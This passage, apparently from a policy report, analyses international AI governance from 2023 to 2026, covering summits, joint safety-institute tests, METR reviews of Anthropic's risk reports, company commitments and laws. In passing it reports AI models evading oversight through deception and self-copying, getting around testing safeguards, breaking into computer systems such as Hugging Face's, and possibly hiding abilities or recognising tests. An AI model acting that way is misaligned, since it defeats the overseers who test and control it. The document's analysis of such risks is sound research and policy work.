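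A clause meant to prevent a weak baseline from lasting would therefore need to favor stronger protection. It could let any government go further than the common standard without losing recognition of its certificates, and make the standard expire unless members replace it with one at least as protective. For advanced AI, it could require a decision on capability limits once agreed tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level. Companies would probably resist such terms more than an ordinary review date, which is a reason to negotiate them before many companies have certificates to defend.

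## Whether diplomatic attention has moved away from catastrophic AI risk

Politicians will tighten an early standard only if they still care about the danger it leaves out. Some critics of convergence think diplomats have stopped talking about AI catastrophes, and that work on compatible rules is partly responsible. The first claim could be true without the second, because diplomats could have lost interest for reasons unrelated to standards.

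### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Gravest risk in the text | Main promises | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Joint study of frontier risks, further summits | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
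| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | "Severe risks", such as help with biological weapons or escape from human oversight | Work on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but didn't join |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; the United States and Britain refused |
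| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | "Potential security aspects" | Voluntary platforms and guidelines | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, including the United States, Britain and China |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is mostly a promise to study catastrophic AI risk. Governments agreed to identify shared risks, write their own policies and support a network of researchers. None promised to restrict anything, so they were not offering binding limits even when the risk had the most diplomatic attention.

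The Seoul summit was more specific. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts, one of which lists ways a model might evade human oversight, including deception and copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but was not part of the agreement.

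The Paris statement proposes no such thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories praise the two earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments made there, but they don't mention severe risk. Their list of six priorities starts with reducing digital divides. The missing thresholds are better evidence of drift than any change of vocabulary, because governments had planned to work on them and then left them out.

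Even the call for research was weaker in the New Delhi declaration than in the Bletchley one. At Bletchley, governments described "deepening our understanding" of frontier risks as "especially urgent". The New Delhi declaration calls "deepening our understanding" of "potential security aspects" only "important". That sentence appears in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated nine days earlier, and the newspaper Aletihad (2026) quotes it from the final version.

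A refusal to sign is harder to interpret. The United States and Britain were the two prominent countries that rejected the Paris statement (Business Standard, 2025). British officials complained, among other things, that it didn't deal adequately with national security, so Britain's refusal was partly a protest against the move away from catastrophic risk. Both countries then signed the New Delhi declaration. Kratsios had rejected global AI governance the day before the declaration's release, and evidently didn't regard signing it as a step towards such governance. India's government held the text back for a day to collect more signatures, and the declaration later had 91 endorsements (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

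### New names for the institutes

The British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit closed. Its new mandate emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new mandate is arguably an improvement for people worried about catastrophic risks.

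The American change was more mixed. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI of America's adversaries. The department also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help the United States dominate international AI standards. The centre kept much of its work on dangerous capabilities, but its new instructions could lead it to oppose an international limit.

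The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also changed its name in December 2025, and its new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The network started with nine countries and the EU, according to GZERO Media, and it still has ten members.

Counting how often governments use the word "safety" would exaggerate the shift away from catastrophic risk, because the institutes have continued to test for some of the dangers that the Paris and New Delhi declarations left out. But by February 2026 the subject had almost disappeared from the summits, where heads of government make public commitments.

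### How the subject came back

Seven months later, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), which called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. Under the proposal, the body could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

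Of the 20 countries among the first signatories, 16 had also signed the Paris statement 19 months earlier. Signing a text that left out severe risks evidently didn't stop those governments from asking for something much stronger. However, the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. Those concerns weren't limited to catastrophic risk. But Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei told the UN that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and that Altman said there that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

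The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses off the agenda. Guterres used the summit to promote his risk-management framework, which his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described beforehand as "not a treaty" and "not regulation".

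Much of the summit was about access to AI. One roundtable dealt with inclusion and linguistic diversity. The Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reports, and participants proposed regional pools of the processors used to run AI. Finland's transport and communications ministry saw good governance and more evenly shared benefits as the summit's main message, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

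Some of this capacity is for safety, although a critic could see the focus on it as the same drift under a safer-sounding title. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team can't do much about an AI-assisted cyberattack, whoever built the model. Shared processors, by contrast, are mainly meant to let more people use AI.

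These events no longer fit a one-way drift away from catastrophic AI risk. It is less clear whether governments as a whole have returned to their 2023 position, because the new texts aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders wrote a call and invited others to sign it, so they didn't have to satisfy anyone who objected. The New Delhi text had to be acceptable to 86 countries, including the United States, China and, according to ThePrint (2026), Russia. A fairer comparison will be possible in May 2027, when the UN's Global Dialogue is supposed to agree on "common understandings" among all member states.

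### Why the agenda changed

Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The change of government helps explain the new American mandate, but not the summit's agenda. Csernatoni had observed in October 2024, a month before the US election, that the French plans played down safety in favour of economic growth.

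Hosts have a lot of influence over these meetings. France wanted investment, and India wanted wider access to AI. India presented its summit as a chance for countries outside the two AI superpowers to shape the technology's future. Fortune (2026) describes the week of India's summit as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. Both hosts had reasons to prefer these subjects that did not depend on a dispute over standards.

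Competition with China probably made American officials less willing to discuss restraint. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones on the day Trump took office, which made a slowdown look more damaging. But the rivalry was still intense in late 2026, when catastrophic risk returned to the agenda. The rivalry therefore better explains why the two governments avoid limits than how often diplomats discuss the danger.

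The agenda may have changed because more countries joined, even if no country changed its priorities. Suppose that all 28 countries at Bletchley cared most about catastrophic risk, and that every country added by the time of New Delhi cared most about access to AI. The share putting catastrophic risk first would fall from 100 percent to 28/86, or about 33 percent. These preferences are hypothetical, and the Bletchley declaration already mentioned digital divides and help for developing countries. But most countries can't build frontier models, so it would be surprising if 86 governments had the same priorities as the original 28.

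Demands for access needn't come at the expense of safety. allAfrica reports that in Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. In September, the campaign group Future of Life Institute similarly welcomed calls for capacity-building along with those for pacing and coordination, but wanted more practical measures (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

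More capable models are the best explanation for the renewed diplomatic attention to catastrophic AI risk. The Norwegian and Finnish call refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The leaders may also have had other motives, but the timing is consistent with this explanation.

The timing gives much less support to the idea that convergence caused the drift. The Seoul texts discuss severe risks in the most detail of any in the series and also put the most emphasis on compatible rules. Leaders there recognised the importance of "interoperability" between countries' frameworks, and ministers wanted it for safety work as well. The word doesn't appear in the Paris statement or the New Delhi draft, so discussion of compatibility faded along with discussion of catastrophic risk.

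Convergence work was also under way when catastrophic risk returned to the diplomatic agenda. In July 2026, the European standards bodies adopted EN 18286 and the international network completed its first guidance on testing. If such work pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda, the subject should have been less likely to return that summer. It might have returned even sooner without the convergence work, and four summits are too few to rule that out. Still, the record contains no positive evidence that convergence displaced it, and the September call requests common standards and a verification body in the same short text.

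### Who does the work

Convergence could still take up time that officials would otherwise spend on security. For the Paris summit, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met for seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes a remit that ranged from technical standards to safety frameworks, so the same delegations dealt with both.

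Brussels and Washington also show signs of overlap. The draft New Delhi declaration went to the EU Council's working party on telecommunications, which had also handled the AI Act. NIST publishes the crosswalks and houses the renamed institute that tests for dangerous capabilities.

The overlap in staff between work on common AI rules and work on binding security obligations is probably smaller for a treaty with inspections, since few arms control specialists sit on committees about audit procedures. A breakdown of staff time and budgets would show how much the two kinds of work compete, but governments seldom publish one.

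Officials who do both jobs can also move from one to the other quickly. Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 and has made frontier AI safety its main focus, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Norway didn't have to create a new forum, because ministers already met to discuss subjects such as their countries' dependence on a few technology suppliers. But a later chair could drop the subject just as easily.

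### How much negotiation governments can manage

Environmental diplomacy has had this problem for longer. In 1993 the American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss warned of "treaty congestion", having counted nearly 900 international legal instruments with significant environmental provisions by 1992. She estimated that a normal treaty negotiation took four or five sessions over 18 months to two years. Governments held six sessions on the climate convention in less than 16 months, while negotiating several other environmental agreements at about the same time.

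That schedule was exhausting, especially for countries with few trained negotiators. It may have made the climate and biodiversity conventions worse or left less energy for carrying them out, but governments still finished both in time for the Earth Summit in June 1992.

In a 2009 paper, Miquel Muñoz, Rachel Thrasher and Adil Najam considered how to measure the "negotiation burden" of environmental treaties. Between 1992 and 2007, 18 major environmental agreements generated 540 meetings and 5,084 decisions, or about 34 meetings and 318 decisions a year. Each agreement averaged fewer than two meetings a year, so the burden came from the number of agreements rather than the demands of any single one.

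AI diplomacy is still far lighter. The New Delhi summit, the first UN Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit together took up eight days of 2026. If each day of meetings required ten days of preparation and follow-up (an invented ratio), they would take 88 working days, or roughly 40 percent of one official's year. The G7, the French-hosted meetings and the standards committees would add much more. A country with two AI specialists would struggle with that, whereas the United States and China could assign more people.

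A shortage of staff is least likely to hold back the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most. It could still weaken a treaty's legitimacy and later enforcement by keeping smaller countries from taking part properly. In Washington and Beijing, the attention of the president and a few senior advisers is probably scarcer than staff. These people don't attend standards committees, but they do go to summits, and a summit that produces only a declaration can use up some of the time they are willing to give to AI.

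### Meetings between crises

Incrementalists can reply that standing bodies increase diplomatic attention rather than dividing a fixed amount of it, because they give officials a reason to keep following a subject after newspapers lose interest. The UN's Scientific Panel, for example, must report to the Dialogue every year, whether or not there has been an accident. UN News (2025) quotes Gill calling the two bodies "building blocks" of a new system for governing technology. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the Dialogue's discussion of safe and secure AI, makes a similar case in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), arguing that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

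The years after Bletchley partly support this reply. The institutes and their network survived the period when summit declarations left out severe risk, and they had trained staff in place when leaders became interested again. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms, a request that would have been empty if none existed. But governments created the institutes to study dangerous AI, so their survival is weak evidence that a committee on audit procedures would keep anyone thinking about catastrophes.

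Standing meetings can also preserve an idea without making progress on it. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers planned to work out thresholds for severe risk. In September 2026, the Norwegian and Finnish call proposed an institution that would convene states when models crossed "capability thresholds", but governments still hadn't agreed on where those thresholds should be.

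## What shared AI evaluations could supply to a binding regime

A capability threshold would work in a treaty only if rival governments could test the same model and get roughly the same result. Government testing institutes have been working on this since 2024, so shared evaluation is more plausible groundwork for binding limits than audit standards or crosswalks.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that AI safety institutes are well placed to help write safety standards because they have technical experts, government backing and contacts abroad. Because the formal route through ISO is slow, the paper suggests dividing the work among three groups of countries. Allies that signed the Seoul Declaration would write standards that depend on shared values, such as safety thresholds for the most advanced models. The United States and China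 would agree on baseline procedures, such as how to respond to incidents. A worldwide group would handle subjects that benefit from wide participation, such as methods for interpreting what happens inside a model.

The allied group now exists as the ten-member network of institutes. It has run three joint tests and completed one guidance document, but it has set no thresholds, and China isn't a member.

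### Three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot from October and November 2024. Teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States gave the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension. Their scores still differed:

| | Singapore | Britain | United States |
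|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after the teams compared code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed because the teams set different limits on the length of answers and used different software to pick out the final number. After they shared their code and logs, the gap shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6. The reading scores differed because the American team put more work into its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step.

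If a treaty required a pause for any model that scored 80 or higher on the reading test, the American result would trigger a pause for Llama, but the British and Singaporean results would not. The team that tried hardest to bring out the model's ability got the highest score, so a government that wanted to keep its own company's model under the limit would have a reason to put less effort into testing it.

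Singapore led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. They gave the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human reviewers found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English.

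Another AI model graded the same answers, and its grades differed from the human reviewers' in 18.9 percent of the Japanese cases and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the AI grader often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

People from different countries can also disagree about what counts as harm. Canadian reviewers found that some of the copyright prompts no longer described a violation under their own law. Copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems, for instance, had expired in Canada in 2016.

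The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The institutes released the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, which the institutes ran in nine languages. The two agents acted safely in about 46 and 23 percent of cases on average. AI graders disagreed with humans in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. Reviewers found some tasks hard to classify, such as one in which an agent might send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

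With so few tasks, chance can change a score considerably. If the tasks were a random sample, a score of 46 percent on 156 of them would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and they warn against reading much into small differences.

British, European and Australian teams ran the part of the exercise that most directly concerned a security risk. They gave two open models 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each, and then varied the settings. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than anything else. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference.

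On the easier benchmark, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49 percent of the exercises, and the other model did so in 57 percent. A treaty would therefore have to specify how many attempts a model gets at each task. A model that completes a dangerous task 10 percent of the time will usually fail a single trial, but it has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten trials.

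### What a treaty would need

The network set out to improve testing methods, so it would be unfair to expect a complete treaty regime from it. But incrementalists expect its work to help build one. A regime to limit dangerous capabilities would need at least eight things:

| Component | Does the network's joint work supply it? |
|---|---|
| Agreed definitions of dangerous capability | In part. Members share criteria for some harms, but haven't agreed how much hacking or weapons skill is too much |
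| Thresholds | No |
| Repeatable tests | In part. This is where the network has made the most progress |
| Trained evaluators | In part, though not in China |
| Access to models | Hardly. Most of the jointly tested models were open ones |
| Incident reports | No |
| Detection of undeclared development | No |
| Consequences | No |

The NAAIMES guidance on repeatable tests addresses several problems that the pilot exposed. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs, report how uncertain their results are, and adjust their prompts on one set of questions but take the final score from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the score. Two teams that follow these rules are more likely to get similar results, and can find out why if their results differ.

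Finding out why testers' results differ may be much harder for the tests that matter most to security. In the pilot, the teams resolved the mathematics discrepancy by showing one another everything. A paper from Canada's institute, summarised by UK AISI, favours as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive material about cyberattacks and about biological, chemical and nuclear hazards. Withholding it is sensible, because publication could help an attacker or let developers train models on the questions. But American and Chinese testers who disagreed about a weapons test might then be unable to compare their work.

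NAAIMES puts the interpretation of results out of scope, which is the guidance's biggest omission. It also excludes tests of agents, safeguards, and how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps a human do something harmful. The document covers existing automated tests, and its stated aim is to support outside evaluators and "trusted adoption" of AI.

Setting a threshold requires interpreting test results. Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would start by asking what evidence would convince policymakers to intervene, and then design a test to produce it. One hypothetical example is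 a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better with a model's help, a kind of study that the network's guidance leaves out.

The institutes haven't yet agreed that their tests should be linked to potential harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports agreement on clear objectives, transparency, quality checks and plain reporting. It lists as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, a government can't tell whether an AI model's score of 60 is cause for concern.

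The joint tests have trained people. The multilingual exercise had 46 listed contributors and the agent exercise had 70, from countries including Kenya, Japan and France. The United States is not listed as a participant in either, although the hacking tests used American software. American officials have still continued to shape the network's methods. The American institute, CAISI (2026), said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of its efforts, and that it would keep advocating American interests in the network. Chinese officials might reasonably want a say in the methods before accepting a verdict based on them.

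The network's work does not oblige companies to report incidents or governments to act on bad results. Some such obligations are developing elsewhere, for example in California's and New York's laws on incident reporting. The network's methods could gain legal force if a regulator adopted them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, already calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, and NAAIMES cites that requirement in its guidance.

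### Testing with a company's help

Most of the models in the joint tests were open for anyone to download, so the evaluators didn't need the developers' cooperation. A treaty would mainly concern advanced models that companies haven't released, and evaluators usually need the developer's help to test those. METR, an independent evaluation group, has shown that much can remain uncertain even with that help.

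Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the part of the February 2026 edition on AI automating research and development. The reviewers found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even though they had also seen some unpublished material.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether a model with harmful goals of its own could cause a catastrophe. It acknowledges that the models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. METR staff reviewed this argument in October, using the company's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought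 the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to base a treaty on such assessments. If risk is low mostly because models have limited ability, a low-risk finding stops being reassuring as models improve. However, the review was fairly brief and relied on a single document, so it can't show what a full inspection would have found.

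More access helps reviewers. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because they had seen examples that the company withheld from the public version. METR also received extensive internal data for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

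Anthropic kept some control over both reviews. For the October review, it could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too small and too closely connected to the company's staff. METR discloses these social ties. The criticism seems right about authority but goes too far if it means that the reviews are useless, since METR has repeatedly published conclusions less favourable than the company's.

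More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how companies should admit outside reviewers. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings, and each company to admit several evaluation organisations. These conditions would make a cooperative assessment more credible. A treaty would also need a right of access that neither the company nor its government could withdraw if the findings were embarrassing.

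### Models that nobody declares

Evaluators can't test a model they don't know about, whereas seismic stations could detect a secret bomb test. Finding an undeclared model would require tracking chips, inspecting data centres or getting a tip from an insider, and the network's joint work covers none of these.

Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a secret model, and their tests would correctly identify it as dangerous half the time. Their chance of catching it is then 5 percent. If the tests were right 90 percent of the time, that chance would rise only to 9 percent. If inspectors instead found half of all secret models, using the original tests, it would rise to 25 percent. In the restraint game, the better search would cut the weight a government must put on the next round from 91 to 67 percent of the weight it puts on the present one, while the better tests would cut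 it only to 85 percent.

Inspectors already know where declared models are, so better tests directly improve the chance of detecting a breach. Shared evaluation would therefore be most valuable in an agreement that already had a reliable way to find large training runs, and would be of little use as a substitute for one.

### Measuring before limiting

Incrementalists can reply that governments cannot write a capability threshold into a treaty until someone can measure the capability. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a version of this argument about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks the world will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. But there is no settled way to measure this risk, and companies' claims are too vague to verify. She would therefore put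 most effort for now into producing and publishing evidence.

Publishing evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it described its methods publicly but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra hopes that a careful reader of such a report can interpret the evidence about as well as its authors. Rival governments would need similar evidence, because neither would accept the other's judgement on trust.

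The reply is convincing for a treaty like Scholefield and colleagues', in which a pause depends on test results, but much less so for a cap on computing power like Finke's. Evaluations would help members of a treaty with a cap decide when to lower or lift it, but they wouldn't have to be in place before the treaty.

A treaty can use an imperfect measurement. If governments know that competent teams' scores differ by up to 10 points, they can set the limit 10 points below the level that worries them. That limit would stop some harmless models, a drawback governments can weigh. But they can't choose a sensible margin if nobody knows how scores relate to danger, even if the teams' scores agree closely. The network plans to work next on best practice for testing agents, but guidance on interpreting the results would be more useful to anyone drafting a threshold.

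## What voluntary AI commitments have become since 2023

A test result can trigger a limit only if somebody has agreed to act on it. Since 2023, AI companies have been promising to act on such results. Some of these promises are now law, others are still voluntary, and Anthropic has withdrawn one of the most important.

### The duty to publish a safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds any. These frameworks began as company policy, with Anthropic publishing one in September 2023 and OpenAI following in December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish one before the French summit of February 2025. By March 2025, 20 companies had made the promise, but METR counted only 12 published frameworks, and the other eight companies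 faced no penalty.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gave the frameworks some legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to meet the AI Act's compulsory duties on systemic risk. Meta had made the Seoul promise but refused to sign the code. California went further with SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

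| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Companies that signed | Companies that signed; others must show they comply with the Act in another way | Every large frontier developer |
| Who sees it | The public, apart from sensitive details | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, apart from sensitive details |
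| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| What happens if a risk is too high | The company doesn't develop or deploy the model | The company doesn't proceed until the risk is acceptable | Whatever the company's framework provides |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

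The duty gained force at each step, but the EU's version is less public than the Seoul one, and California's doesn't require a company to stop. Zhipu AI hasn't signed the European code, so the Seoul list is the only one of the three that both American and Chinese developers signed.

SB 53 is still the incrementalists' best example from AI. The law's findings state that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that some reported too little. Legislators therefore made a voluntary practice compulsory, using its unevenness as a reason. The law also requires each company to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards. This is one of the few places where convergence work enters a binding rule on catastrophic risk, though a company could probably comply by describing limited use of those standards.

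California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He then commissioned an expert report, which proposed an approach called "trust but verify", and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 follows the report's approach, trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving officials the means to check what they claim.

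California required practices that leading companies already followed and dropped the ban those companies didn't want. New York's governor later removed a similar ban from that state's bill. These cases show which provisions most easily become law. They are much weaker evidence that pledges displaced the bans, because neither governor's known objections rested on the voluntary commitments.

SB 53 may also be a first step. Ziosi and colleagues expect it to produce evidence for later policy, and they want California to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also note that Illinois and New York have adopted similar frameworks.

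### The promise to stop

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise came closer than anything else in the voluntary texts to a limit on dangerous AI, but no American law has made it compulsory.

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic similarly promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, which is the problem in the restraint game.

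SB 53 was already in force and didn't prevent the change. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and from then on it has to comply only with the new version. A law of this type can enforce a company's commitments while still allowing the company to weaken them. It might even encourage companies to promise less, because they can be fined only for breaking commitments they have made. A $1 million fine is far too small to explain Anthropic's decision, but larger fines would strengthen the incentive.

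Anthropic kept publishing risk reports and letting METR review them, but it dropped its promise of restraint. Downs would predict roughly this, because publishing a report sets a company back much less than falling behind its rivals does. The outcome also weakens the hope that practice alone will turn voluntary restraint into a binding limit, since Anthropic concluded after more than two years of practice that it couldn't make the promise by itself.

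### The G7 code and the European treaty

The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its 11 actions include testing models, reporting incidents and investing in security. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies describe how they follow the code, and about 20 organisations reported in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but nobody checks them or penalises companies that don't take part. The code has added no new duties since it was published.

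Unlike the other texts, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty. It requires its members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks to these, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But each government decides what measures are appropriate.

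The convention exempts much of what a security agreement would need to control. It doesn't cover national defence. Members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. Research on systems that aren't yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A dangerous model that a company or an army kept in its own laboratory could therefore escape most of the convention's duties.

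The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU and 18 countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed it, but that none had ratified it as of March 2026. The treaty was therefore not in force 18 months after it opened, a slow start similar to that of older framework conventions. Even if every signatory ratified it, it would contain no limit on dangerous capabilities.

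### Washington changes its mind twice

In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the promises called for third-party oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The White House called the companies' voluntary commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The text of the commitments, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, states that the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that built on the commitments, according to the White House's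 *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Biden administration had stated its aim of binding rules, as Bodansky and Diringer advise, but stating that aim can't stop the next president from revoking a rule that Congress hasn't made law.

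The second change came in the spring of 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes it to models that can find security flaws extraordinarily fast, starting with Anthropic's Mythos. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers for access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing that draft after industry objected and that the final order cut the period to 30 days.

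The government then refused to publish the framework that carries out the order. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described critics' fears that officials were quietly deciding which companies got a head start. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that a nominally voluntary arrangement can be hard to refuse. The commitment has become binding in practice before becoming binding in law. The government can therefore introduce or abandon it quickly, and foreign governments can hardly rely on it because they aren't allowed to read it.

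### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone.

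| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external attempts to make models misbehave | Monitoring of abilities and alignment during training and deployment |
| Outside oversight | Promised in part, with no auditor specified | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Unauthorised access to computer systems | Tests for cyber risks | Companies should ensure that models don't do it |
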